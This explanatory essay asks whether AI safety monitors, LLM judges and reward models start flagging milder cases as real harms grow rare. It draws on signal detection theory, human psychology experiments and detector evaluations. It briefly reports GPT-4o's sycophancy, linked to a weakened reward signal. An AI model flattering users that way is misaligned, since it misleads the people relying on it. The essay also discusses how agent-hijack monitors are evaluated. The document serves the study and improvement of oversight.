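# Do AI monitors and reward models widen their harm concepts as true harms become rare?

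## What widening means and how to recognise it

A monitor is any person or system that reads text and flags harmful items. AI companies and online platforms run monitors over large volumes of users' posts, chatbot prompts and answers, and the recorded actions of software agents. Psychologists have direct evidence that people doing this kind of work widen their concept of the target when clear cases become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found this effect with coloured dots, threatening faces and unethical research proposals in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). Whether automated monitors do the same is a newer question, and the figures that monitors usually produce are poor evidence for answering it.

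Suppose a monitor reads a million messages a month. In January, 1% of the messages are harmful, and the monitor raises 18,900 flags. By December, the harmful share, or base rate, has fallen a hundredfold to 0.01%, but the monitor still raises about 10,100 flags. Someone who saw only the flags would think harm had fallen by a little less than half.

A monitor that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, in both January and December, produces exactly these two counts without changing at all. The counts therefore don't show that the monitor has widened, meaning that it now flags messages it would have passed had the same messages appeared in January. (Narrowing is the opposite change, in which the monitor passes messages it would earlier have flagged.)

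### Four kinds of judge

Four kinds of judge do this work, and the line between harmful and harmless sits somewhere different in each.

A human rater reads the item and decides whether it is harmful, usually with the help of written guidelines. The decision depends partly on the guidelines and partly on the rater's own judgment, and even specialists disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated chatbot answers to people in distress agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

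A trained classifier is a model that engineers fit to examples, often thousands, labelled safe or unsafe. It typically scores each new item, and the engineers choose the score above which an item is flagged. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is not given the policy behind its labels and has to infer the boundary from the examples.

An LLM judge is a general language model that receives an item and an instruction or written policy in its prompt, then writes a verdict or score. Editing the policy can be enough to change the judge's standard.

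A reward model scores another model's outputs, and developers train that model to get higher scores. The scores shape what the trained model learns to avoid, even if the reward model never flags anything. OpenAI partly attributed a period of sycophancy (excessive agreeableness) in GPT-4o to changes that had weakened its "primary reward signal".

### Scores, criteria and d′

Signal detection theory describes all four in the same terms. It dates from the 1950s, and psychologists use it to measure separately how well an observer can distinguish two things and how readily the observer says "yes". Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a person on a foggy street at night who thinks someone may be approaching. Footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence. This number varies even when the facts are the same, so it is sometimes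 high when nobody is there and low when somebody is close by.

A monitor is in the same position. Suppose it gives each item a single score for how harmful the item looks. Harmless items vary in score, since a murder scene in a novel looks worse than a recipe. Harmful items vary too, and some look mild. If we plot the scores of harmless and harmful items as two curves, the curves overlap, and a monitor that uses only these scores will make mistakes in the overlap.

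In the standard version of the theory, both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. The scale is arbitrary, so we can set the harmless scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The harmful scores then average d′ (read "d prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A large d′ means the two kinds of item are easy to tell apart. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", but that word also means the share of harmful items that a monitor flags, so Landy's other term, "discriminability", is safer.

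The criterion, or threshold, is the score above which the monitor flags an item. A flagged item is a hit if it is harmful and a false alarm if it is harmless. An unflagged item is a miss if it is harmful and a correct rejection if it is harmless. With d′ = 2 and the criterion at 1, halfway between the average scores for harmless and harmful items, the monitor flags 84% of harmful items and 16% of harmless ones. Lowering the criterion to 0.5 raises these rates to 93% and 31% without improving the monitor's ability to distinguish harmful items from harmless ones.

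We can also work backwards from the two rates to the criterion and d′. The monitor in the opening case wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, so its criterion is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. It catches 90% of harmful messages, so the harmful average is another 1.28 above the criterion. Its d′ is therefore about 3.6, which is much better than the other monitor's d′ of 2.

### Three changes that look alike

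Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. If p is the base rate, H the share of harmful items that the monitor flags and F the share of harmless items that it flags (its false-positive rate), then

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

In January, the monitor in the opening case flags 9,000 of 10,000 harmful messages and 9,900 of 990,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%. In December, it flags 90 of 100 harmful messages and 9,999 of 999,900 harmless ones, and its precision is 0.9%. A reviewer who used to find real harm in about every second flag now finds it in about one in 112. The reviewer will feel as though the monitor has begun to treat almost everything as harmful, although H, F and the criterion have not changed.

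A base rate of 0.01% is realistic. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania. Published evaluations mostly use data in which harms are far more common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of systems that look for signs of attack in AI agents' records, and found test sets in which 16% to 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies. None of the eleven varied that share. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's misbehaviour, does correct for rarity, but uses a base rate of 8%. Under its standard, a monitor is informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and has a precision of at least 70%. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor that misses exactly 25% of cases can meet that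 standard while flagging up to 2.8% of harmless items. At 0.01%, a monitor with the same miss rate could flag only about one harmless item in 31,000.

Precision can also fall without any widening if the harmless items change, as they may in practice, because this changes F. The formula carries over from one base rate to another only under label shift, where the proportions of harmful and harmless items change but each kind looks the same as before. Abbasi and colleagues took a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a random attack outscores a random harmless session 87.9% of the time. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.076. When they kept the detector and its threshold fixed and varied only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks, precision moved between 0.039 and 0.117.

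Now suppose the criterion itself falls from 2.33 to 2.0 between January and December, with d′ unchanged. The monitor then flags 2.3% of harmless messages, up from 1%, and catches 95% of harmful ones.

| Month and criterion | Harmful messages | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, criterion 2.33 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| December, criterion still 2.33 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
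| December, criterion 2.0 | 100 | 95 | about 22,700 | 0.4% |

This is widening in the plain sense, since every message with a score between 2.0 and 2.33 used to pass and is now flagged. It hardly shows in the precision column. Precision has fallen sharply in both versions of December, and the drop from 0.9% to 0.4% is no larger than the one Abbasi and colleagues produced by changing the harmless sessions. The flag count is a clearer sign, because it is now higher than in January, but a run of unusually awkward harmless messages could raise it too.

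The monitor can also change how it ranks items. When only the criterion moves, the monitor still rates item A as more harmful than item B. In a re-ranking, B overtakes A, perhaps because the monitor now gives more weight to rude words and less to threats. Some items that used to pass are now flagged, which is widening, and some that used to be flagged now pass, which is narrowing. The monitor as a whole has widened only if more items become flagged than stop being flagged.

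Summary statistics can miss a re-ranking, so a stable AUROC is not evidence that verdicts on individual items are stable. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave language models the same 2,000 items in different random batches of 25 and asked for a verdict on each item. For harmful comments and short exam answers, a new batch changed 11–22% of the decisions of the five smaller models in the study. Yet AUROC, measured against human labels, differed from that of one-at-a-time grading by no more than 0.033. Some items moved up in the ranking and others moved down, and the effects on AUROC nearly cancelled on average. Because the batches were random, the experiment did not test the effect of rarity.

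### Where the criterion ought to go

Since a criterion can move, it is fair to ask where it should move when harm becomes rare. Begin with a monitor that wants only to make as few errors as possible. It should flag an item with score x whenever harm is the likelier explanation of that score. By Bayes' rule this means whenever

p × (height of the harmful curve at x) > (1 − p) × (height of the harmless curve at x).

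Dividing through, the ratio of the two heights, called the likelihood ratio, has to exceed (1 − p)/p. For two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and d′, the ratio works out as exp(d′x − d′²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the error-minimising criterion:

x* = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′.

With d′ = 2 and half of all items harmful, the logarithm is zero and x* is 1.0, the midpoint. At a base rate of 6%, the logarithm is 2.75 and x* rises to about 2.4. Judging an item harmful requires stronger evidence when harm is rarer, because an ambiguous item is then more likely to be harmless.

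Moving the criterion from 1.0 to 2.4 cuts false alarms from 16% of harmless items to under 1%, but it also cuts hits from 84% of harmful items to 35%. Total errors still fall, from about 16% of all items to 4.7%. A monitor that never flagged anything would be wrong on only 6% of items, so minimising total errors is a bad goal for a safety team.

The remedy is to weigh the errors. Let C_miss be what a miss costs compared with a correct flag, and C_FA what a false alarm costs compared with correctly letting an item pass. The criterion with the lowest expected cost is then

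x* = d′/2 + [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(C_FA/C_miss)] / d′.

When a miss is worse than a false alarm, the second logarithm is negative and lowers the criterion. Landy's example is the airport baggage screener. Bombs are rare, which favours a strict criterion, but missing one is far worse than a false alarm, which favours a lenient one. At a base rate of 6%, the two effects cancel and the criterion returns to the midpoint when a miss is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

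The base-rate and payoff terms add. In *“Utilizing” Signal Detection Theory* (2014), Lynn and Barrett simulated an observer with d′ = 2 and measured how far the best criterion lay above the midpoint. Lowering the base rate from 50% to 30% raised the criterion by 0.4. Penalising false alarms more than misses, with the base rate at 50%, also raised it by 0.4. Making both changes together raised it by 0.8.

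Because of this additivity, a fall in the base rate raises the best criterion however bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, as long as that ratio and d′ stay the same. So if harm becomes rarer and nothing else changes, a monitor should narrow its concept of harm rather than widen it. With d′ unchanged, even keeping the same criterion is best only if a miss has become worse relative to a false alarm. In the opening case, a criterion of 2.33 is best in January if a miss is 15 times as bad as a false alarm, but in December only if it is about 1,500 times as bad.

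How much each kind of error matters can change along with the base rate. A review team with fewer serious cases may have time to spare, so each false alarm matters less, and a deployer might then lower the threshold on purpose. The formula also assumes that the monitor takes the current base rate into account. If a system outputs probabilities, engineers can correct them for the new base rate, but Landy notes that people choose criteria badly when the base rate is far from one half. The formula is therefore a standard for evaluating monitors and does not predict how any of them will behave.

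### Judging the same items again

Flag counts, precision and AUROC do not show whether a monitor's concept of harm has widened. Neither does the harm rate that a company reports, because that rate often comes from the monitor itself. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on maintaining safety classifiers, observes that safety for language models has no agreed formal definition, and that in practice it is defined by whatever the deployed classifier flags. Where that is so, a monitor that widens its concept of harm also raises the measured base rate, and the extra flags look like extra harm.

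Researchers can distinguish these explanations by having the monitor judge the same set of items twice, once while harm is common in the surrounding stream and once while it is rare. If only precision has fallen, the verdicts stay the same. If the monitor's criterion has dropped, some borderline items change from pass to flag, clear items keep their verdicts, and no flags become passes. If its ranking of the items has changed, verdicts change in both directions. Most of the items should be borderline, because verdicts on obvious cases might not change even after a considerable shift. Engineers can run a version of this check on a live system by using the fixed items as a standing probe set.

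The comparison does not require anyone to know which items are truly harmful. In their experiments on people, Levari and colleagues noted that "Is this dot blue?" and "Is this face threatening?" have no objectively correct answer, so they could not count hits and false alarms or calculate d′ and a criterion in the usual way. Instead, they compared early and late verdicts on the same shades. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) did calculate both measures, but first had to declare one half of the colour range "blue". Establishing a correct answer is at least as hard for harm, given how often clinicians disagree about a single chatbot answer.

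The test needs a control because verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to the base rate. People tire, and language models react to trivial details of a prompt. Levari and colleagues had a control group judge a stream in which blue dots stayed equally common, and its early and late verdicts were nearly identical. Xie and Alanwar measured how many decisions changed when they renamed the labels or reworded the instruction. New batches changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more decisions than the larger of these two effects. A test of widening in an LLM judge would have to subtract a similar baseline, then show that the remaining changes are mostly from pass to flag when harm is rare.

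## Why people flag milder cases when serious ones become rare

Levari and colleagues ran this kind of test on 342 Harvard students across seven studies. Five of the studies used coloured dots. Each dot appeared on a screen for half a second, and the student then pressed one key for "blue" or another for "not blue". The shades ran from very purple to very blue, and the researchers counted the bluer half as blue so that they could control how common blue dots were.

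In Study 1, 21 students each judged 1,000 dots. For the first 200 dots, the two halves of the scale were equally common. The mix then stayed the same for one group. For the other group, the share of blue dots fell to 40%, 28% and 16% over the next 150 dots, then stayed at 6% until the end. By the last 200 dots, the second group was calling shades blue that they had called "not blue" at the start.

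A replication shows how large the change can be. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) repeated the dot task with 60 adults aged 18 to 35 and 60 aged 60 or over. As an example, they chose a shade about a third of the way from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, the share of younger adults who called this shade blue rose from 19% in the first 200 trials to 73% in the last 200.

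### Warnings, pay and sudden changes

In Study 2, Levari and colleagues told the students in the decreasing group at the outset that "blue dots are going to become less common", but the students' concept of blue still widened. This suggests that the widening didn't happen simply because students expected a steady supply of blue dots.

In Study 3, a third of the students whose blue dots became rare received no special instruction. Another third were told to do their best to give the same answer whenever a dot reappeared. The rest were told this too, and were offered a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent people in the study. All three groups widened their concept of blue. The bonus seemed to weaken the effect, with a coefficient of 15.34, compared with 21.98 for no instruction and 27.84 for the instruction alone. Because only five of the 91 students could win the $10, the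 study provides little evidence about what a strong incentive would do.

In Study 4, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 6% in a single step for some students and gradually for others. The two groups' results did not differ detectably, so the effect does not depend on a decline too slow to notice. In Study 5, the share rose from 6% to 50%, and students narrowed their concept of blue so that it no longer included some of the middle shades.

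| Study | Students analysed | Change in the stream | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dots | 21 | 50% to 6% blue | 12.50 (8.85 to 16.09) |
| 2. Dots, with warning | 39 | 50% to 6% blue | 21.74 (17.83 to 25.77) |
| 3. Dots, no instruction | 91 in the whole study | 50% to 6% blue | 21.98 (18.44 to 25.49) |
| 3. Dots, told to be consistent | | 50% to 6% blue | 27.84 (23.72 to 31.88) |
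| 3. Dots, told and offered a bonus | | 50% to 6% blue | 15.34 (12.13 to 18.38) |
| 4. Dots, gradual change | 37 in the whole study | 50% to 6% blue | 15.92 (11.63 to 20.36) |
| 4. Dots, abrupt change | | 50% to 6% blue | 15.26 (11.04 to 19.45) |
| 5. Dots, reversed | 22 | 6% to 50% blue | −8.13 (−12.31 to −4.05) |
| 6. Faces | 48 | 50% to 6% threatening | 4.84 (3.12 to 6.53) |
| 7. Research proposals | 84 | 33% to 4% unethical | 5.10 (3.09 to 7.10) |

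The coefficients come from a regression that predicts each answer from the item, the trial number and the student's group. Each one measures the difference between the two groups in how the link between item and answer changed over time. A coefficient can't be converted into a distance along the colour scale. The dots, faces and proposals also had different scales, so the table does not show that the effect on colour is several times the effect on ethics.

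### From dots to ethics

In Study 6, the researchers replaced the dots with 60 computer-generated faces, made by blending the least threatening faces in an existing set into the most threatening ones. Students decided whether each person was a threat. When threatening faces became rare, students began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless.

Study 7 is the closest of the seven to harm labelling, because students read short descriptions of experiments and decided whether to allow them. The researchers wrote 381 proposals for experiments on human volunteers, and 361 people recruited online rated whether each should go ahead. The researchers kept the 273 proposals on which raters agreed most and sorted them into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. The students then acted as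 an ethics board, each approving or rejecting 240 proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Devine and colleagues found the same among younger adults, whose rejection rate rose from 33% to 50% for proposals that earlier raters had placed about a third of the way up the scale from unethical to ethical.

An ethics board of students differs from a moderation team in ways that could matter. The students judged proposals averaging 25 words by their own sense of what was acceptable, without a written policy or any discussion of hard cases. Levari later found the effect when people judged whether news stories were true, which is a little closer to the work platforms do.

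### Judging by comparison

An observer trying to avoid errors should set a higher threshold for flagging a case as true cases become rarer, but the students' threshold fell. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), point out that standard models of categorisation, which optimise accuracy, become more likely to put a borderline case in whichever category has become more common. A small neural network that they trained did the same.

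Levari and colleagues suggest that people judge most things by comparison with other things they have seen. This often works well, as when yellow bananas run out and a shopper rightly starts counting speckled ones as ripe. But it works badly for categories meant to stay fixed. A police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault just because violent crime has fallen.

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci set out in 1965, turns this idea into a formula. The judgment J of an item is a weighted average of two comparisons:

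J = wR + (1 − w)F.

R is the item's place in the range the judge has seen, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. F is the item's rank, the share of items seen that fall below it. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much R counts compared with F.

Suppose the items in a stream are spread evenly in severity from 0 to 1, w = 0.5, and the judge flags any item with J above 0.5. An item in the middle has R = 0.5, because it is halfway up the range, and F = 0.5, because half of the items are milder. Its J is therefore 0.5, exactly on the boundary.

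Now let 94% of the items fall in the lower half of the scale, still evenly spread within each half. A few very severe items still turn up, so the range is the same as before and the middle item keeps R = 0.5. Its rank has changed a great deal, though, because 94% of items are now milder:

J = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.72.

The same item now seems as severe as an item at 0.72 used to. For an item of severity x in the lower half, F is 0.94 × x/0.5, or 1.88x. Its J is 0.5x + 0.94x = 1.44x, which reaches 0.5 when x is about 0.35. The boundary has therefore moved from 0.50 to about 0.35, so the judge now also flags all items between those two values.

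How far it moves depends on w. In the table, every judge begins with a boundary of 0.50 and flags half of all items.

| Weight on range (w) | Boundary when 6% of items are in the upper half | Share of all items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (range only) | 0.50 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 35% |
| 0 (rank only) | 0.27 | 50% |

The last column shows why widening can hide progress. At w = 0.5, the share of items in the upper half has fallen by 44 percentage points, but the share that the judge flags has fallen by only 15. A judge who went by rank alone would report no improvement, no matter how the stream changed.

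The formula can also explain why warnings and instructions don't stop the widening. If people automatically compare each item with recent ones, a purplish dot will still look blue after a run of purple dots, even to someone who knows that blue dots will become rare. But the theory has a free parameter, w, that lets the formula produce anything from no widening to complete compensation, so testing it requires more than showing again that the boundary moves.

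### Stretching the range

Levari's *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022) tested whether people judge an item partly by where it falls in the range of items they have seen. If they do, adding more extreme items should cancel the effect of rarity. An ambiguous item would still rank higher among the items seen, but it would sit lower in their range. Albrecht and Spektor report that the effect shrank or disappeared when Levari extended the range of the rare category in this way.

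The worked example shows why both outcomes are possible. Stretching the upper half of the scale so that the most severe item is at 2 instead of 1, with 6% of items still above 0.5, halves R for every item in the lower half. With w = 0.5, the boundary then moves back from 0.35 to 0.42, about half of the way to 0.50. With w = 0.8, stretching the top to about 1.28 is enough to bring the boundary all the way back to 0.50.

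This result is harder to explain if people compare each item with the average of what they have seen. In the same example, the average severity falls from 0.50 to 0.28 when severe items become rare. Doubling the top of the scale raises the average only to 0.31 because so few items are near the top, and a boundary that followed the average would hardly recover.

### The pull of earlier answers

Other accounts start from the observation that each judgment depends on the few before it, and don't use ranks or ranges. In *Sequence Effects in the Categorization of Tones Varying in Frequency*, Stewart and Brown (2004) had people sort ten tones into two categories, and found that tones up to two trials back affected how they sorted the current one. They proposed that people keep no lasting memory of how high each tone is, and sort a new tone only by how it differs from the last few.

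Robert Wilson proposed a model of this general type for the data of Levari and colleagues in 2018. Devine and colleagues, with Wilson among them, set it out and applied it to their own results. If p is the probability that a person calls the current dot blue, the model can be written as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁s + b₂S + b₃C.

Here s is the colour of the current dot, S is a running total of earlier colours and C is a running total of earlier answers. In both totals, recent trials count for more. The b terms are weights that the researchers estimate from each person's answers, and b₀ measures a general leaning towards "blue".

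Earlier colours and earlier answers have opposite effects on the next judgment. After a run of purple dots, the next dot looks bluer, which psychologists call contrast. But people also tend to repeat their answers, so the run of "not blue" answers makes another "not blue" more likely. The concept of blue widens when contrast is stronger. The equation has no term for prevalence, so both effects act on every judgment, even when blue dots are common. They produce a visible shift in the boundary only when the mix of dots changes.

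The model predicts that people who repeat their past answers more should widen their concepts less, and the older adults in the dot task fit this. The share of them who called the illustrative shade blue rose from 30% to 58%, a smaller change than among younger adults, and the fitted model gave their past answers more weight. In the ethics task, older adults showed no statistically significant widening. But the fitted weight on past answers did not differ notably between the age groups in that task, so repetition cannot fully explain why older adults were steadier.

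Changing only how often items appear may not show which account is right. Mühlbauer, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025), replicated the colour effect in two experiments and found that range-frequency theory could predict its size and time course. Criterion-setting theory, in which the boundary drifts towards the average of recent items, could predict them too. Making blue dots rare changes the ranks, the average and the run of recent answers together, so models built on any of these can fit. Stretching the range distinguishes the models better, because it changes the range value R a lot and the average only slightly.

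### Has the concept changed, or only the answer?

Someone who starts pressing "blue" for a purplish dot may see the dot differently. Or the dot may look the same, but the person may have a wider idea of what counts as blue. Or neither may have changed, and the person may just have gradually become more willing to press "blue". In signal detection terms, all three can look like a lower criterion.

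Devine, Germain and colleagues (2022) argue in *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments* that changed vision can't fully explain the effect, because it also occurs with written proposals and news stories. They add that in Levari's 2022 work, a model that updated the boundary over many trials outperformed a model meant to represent a visual after-effect, which used only the previous item.

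A habit of using both answers is harder to rule out. Students with two keys in front of them for an hour may feel that they ought to use both. Those in Study 2 had been told that blue dots would become less common, so they had no reason to keep their answers balanced. That is evidence against deliberate balancing, but they could still have done it without thinking.

Mühlbauer removed the category from the task by having people judge how similar colours were to one another, without calling any of them blue. When 90% of the colours came from one category, people perceived the similarities differently than when the two categories were equally common. A habit of pressing "blue" cannot produce that result. The result could still reflect an effect on colour vision, however, and we can infer little from it about ethics or harm.

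Another test is whether the wider standard carries over to a case outside the stream. In a study by Devine and colleagues, 419 women aged 18 to 28 judged whether pictured bodies were overweight. In one group, the share of heavier bodies fell from 50% to 6%. This group judged one body of normal weight to be overweight 11% of the time at the start and 25% at the end, compared with 8% and 9% in the group whose mix stayed constant. Before and after the task, each woman also picked the picture most like her own body and said whether it was overweight. If the women had acquired a broader concept of "overweight", they might have applied it to themselves, but on average they did not. However, an exploratory analysis found that the women whose judgments of other bodies shifted most towards "overweight" were more likely to start calling themselves overweight. The average result is some evidence that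 the change was limited to the task, though people have years of other information about their own bodies, which may make those judgments unusually hard to shift.

It would also help to know how long the change lasts. Albrecht and Spektor note that it is unclear whether rarity changes a category permanently or only while the local context lasts. An experiment could restore the original mix, or send people home and test them the next day on the same borderline items. If the boundary returned to its original position at once, recent items would explain most of the shift. If the shift persisted, and people also applied the new boundary in a different task with a different kind of answer, the case that their concept had changed would be much stronger.

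A moderator might wrongly remove a post because of a short-lived effect of the items they saw recently, or because their concept of harm has changed. The cause makes no difference to the person whose post was removed, but it matters for preventing the next mistake, because a short-lived effect might wear off over a weekend and a changed concept would not.

### Who widens, and on what

All seven original studies used students at one university, and Study 1 had only about ten in each group. Each student made hundreds of judgments, so the results describe those students fairly precisely, but they are much weaker evidence of how people in general differ. The older adults are one sign that people do differ, and confidence may be another factor. In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2026), Ammalainen and Eppinger asked 81 people to sort fictional characters into two types. For one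 group, they cut the share of the target type from 50% to 10%. People who had been more confident before the change made fewer false alarms after it. This correlation does not show that making reviewers more confident would stop their boundary from shifting.

The effect may also depend on how quickly people judge items. According to Devine and colleagues, the dots in the original studies were about 0.85 seconds apart, while the proposals, where the effect was smallest, were about five seconds apart. Older adults, who widened their concepts less than younger adults, also took 2.4 seconds longer over each proposal. Either a longer gap weakens the comparison with earlier items, or people who take more care over an answer resist the effect, and the existing data do not show which. Serious cases in professional work can be days apart, and experiments lasting an hour or so cannot show whether the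 effect survives gaps that long.

Svoboda and Metskas, in a 2024 replication report for Clearer Thinking, repeated the body-size study with 201 women and did not find the effect. Their coefficient was 0.53, which was not statistically significant, compared with 3.85 in the original. They also found a flaw in the original design, which they had copied. The dividing line between "thin" and "overweight" pictures was so low that nearly all the ambiguous bodies counted as overweight, and so became rare along with the obvious cases. As a result, the original study's 25% figure for the body of normal weight is based on only 80 of the 42,600 judgments the group made in its last 200 trials. The dot studies had plenty of relevant judgments, because most of the ambiguous shades were on the purple side and became more common as blue dots became rarer.

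The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against the effect, and a differently designed experiment supports it. In *Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception* (2020), women who had trained on pictures of underweight bodies later judged about six more pictures overweight than women who had trained on neutral ones. Training on overweight bodies had roughly the opposite effect.

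The effect also seems to depend on the subject matter. Albrecht and Spektor summarise the body-size work as showing an effect for women's bodies but not men's. The title of Devine, Germain and colleagues (2025), *Changes in the prevalence of muscular, but not thin, bodies*, suggests a narrower exception, in which young men's judgments shift with the prevalence of muscular bodies but not thin ones. Either pattern is hard to explain with a theory based only on ranks and ranges, because changing the mix of pictures alters an item's rank in the same way whether the pictures show thin men or thin women. If judgments shift for one and not the other, people's existing beliefs about the subject must also play a part. The same could be true of harm, and a moderator's standard might stay fixed for one kind of abuse while drifting for another.

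The evidence from medical images is weaker. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) tested a large sample of online volunteers on pictures of skin lesions. Without feedback, the volunteers became slightly more willing to call a lesion a target when targets were rare, but the shift was not statistically reliable.

People can widen a category even when each case has a right answer, as with lesions but not with shades near the edge of blue. The extra flags are then clear mistakes. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), 98 people searched for a letter T among Ls. They more often reported a T that was not there when it was present in 20% of displays than when it was present in 80%. Another 106 people did the same search but learned after every trial whether they had been right, and they missed the T more often when it was rare.

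## When people miss rare harms instead: the role of feedback

Cox's second group showed the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of search displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Two years later, Wolfe's group had people look for guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays, and misses again rose considerably when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu and colleagues report that this was mainly because people adopted a stricter criterion, so they were less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon. Vigilance experiments in the 1960s, in which people watched for an occasional signal over a long period, had produced similar results.

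*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People used a stricter criterion when targets were rare, with a standardised difference of 1.80 (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is very large for psychology. Their d′ did not change reliably. The direction of the criterion shift is much less doubtful than its size. The true difference may be smaller, because small studies tended to report bigger shifts, and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

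Most of the low-prevalence conditions in these studies had targets in 2% to 5% of displays. Harms on a large AI service can be hundreds of times rarer. The closest evidence is *The ultra-rare-item effect*, in which Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of search trials and found that people are highly prone to error on extremely rare items.

### Radiologists at work

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake, so evidence from professionals doing their normal jobs is worth more. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months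 after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in the clinic.

The clinic and the session differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated, so it is unlikely to explain why they found more cancers.

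The false-positive rate was 27% in the session and 20% in the clinic, a difference that was not statistically significant. If we take both pairs of rates at face value, the criterion was 0.61 in the session and 0.84 in the clinic, and d′ was 1.8 and 1.4, respectively. The stricter criterion alone would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%. The rest of the increase would have to come from something else, such as less thorough searching or another difference between the two settings.

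Whether the radiologists' strictness was a mistake depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm. If the same rates held for 10,000 women, 30 of whom had cancer, radiologists using the clinic's standard would miss about five more cancers than with the session's standard, but would give about 700 fewer healthy women a false alarm. The clinic's standard would be worse if missing a cancer is more than about 130 times as bad as a false alarm.

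There is also evidence of a prevalence effect outside radiology. Evans and colleagues cite it for experts who screen for cervical cancer, and Lyu and colleagues cite similar evidence for airport screeners.

### The same dots, with and without feedback

Participants in many search experiments learn after each trial whether they were right, but Levari's students did not. Lyu and colleagues tested whether this difference explains why rarity had opposite effects in the two kinds of study. They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged dots on the purple-to-blue scale in two runs of 600 trials, one with feedback after every answer and one without. In both runs, 50% of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the scale. The share then dropped straight to 10% without warning.

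Once blue dots were rare, people were less likely to call a dot of any given shade blue if they got feedback, and more likely if they didn't. The same people did the task both ways, so differences between people can't explain this. Their d′ (how well they could tell blue dots from the others) stayed largely the same, so the change was mainly in their criterion (how blue a dot had to look before they called it blue). In a pilot version, the shift with feedback was about twice as large as the shift without it.

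A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the dots with shapes ranging from bumpy ("Kiki") to rounded ("Bouba"). As rounded shapes became rare, people again became stricter when they received feedback. People who started with the run without feedback widened their concept of "Bouba" during it, but those who did that run second kept roughly the standard they had just learned with feedback. In the experiment with coloured dots, people who started with feedback also carried a stricter standard into the next run, but they still widened their concept from there.

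Lyu and colleagues also tried different colours, textured patches instead of plain ones, and a task in which people pressed a key only for targets. None of these changes reversed the effect the way feedback did.

### Counting yeses and counting errors

Lyu and colleagues propose that rarity pushes people in opposite directions, depending on what they keep track of. For example, someone with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1 says "yes" to 84% of targets and 16% of non-targets. In 100 trials with 50 targets, this person says "yes" 50 times and makes eight misses and eight false alarms. In 100 trials with 10 targets, the same person using the same criterion says "yes" only about 23 times and makes about 14 false alarms and fewer than two misses.

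Without feedback, people can notice only that they are saying "yes" less often. They may conclude that they have become too strict and start saying "yes" to doubtful cases. When they get feedback, they learn that about nine in ten of their errors are false alarms, and they become more cautious about saying "yes".

The table shows where each correction would lead if this person carried it through completely. A real person could stop anywhere along the way.

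| Aim when targets fall to 10% | Criterion | Targets flagged | Non-targets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same criterion | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| Still say "yes" half of the time | 0.13 | 97% | 45% |
| Still make as many misses as false alarms | 1.72 | 61% | 4% |
| Make as few errors as possible | 2.10 | 46% | 2% |

A person who balances the two kinds of error moves closer to the criterion that produces the fewest errors, but misses 39% of the targets.

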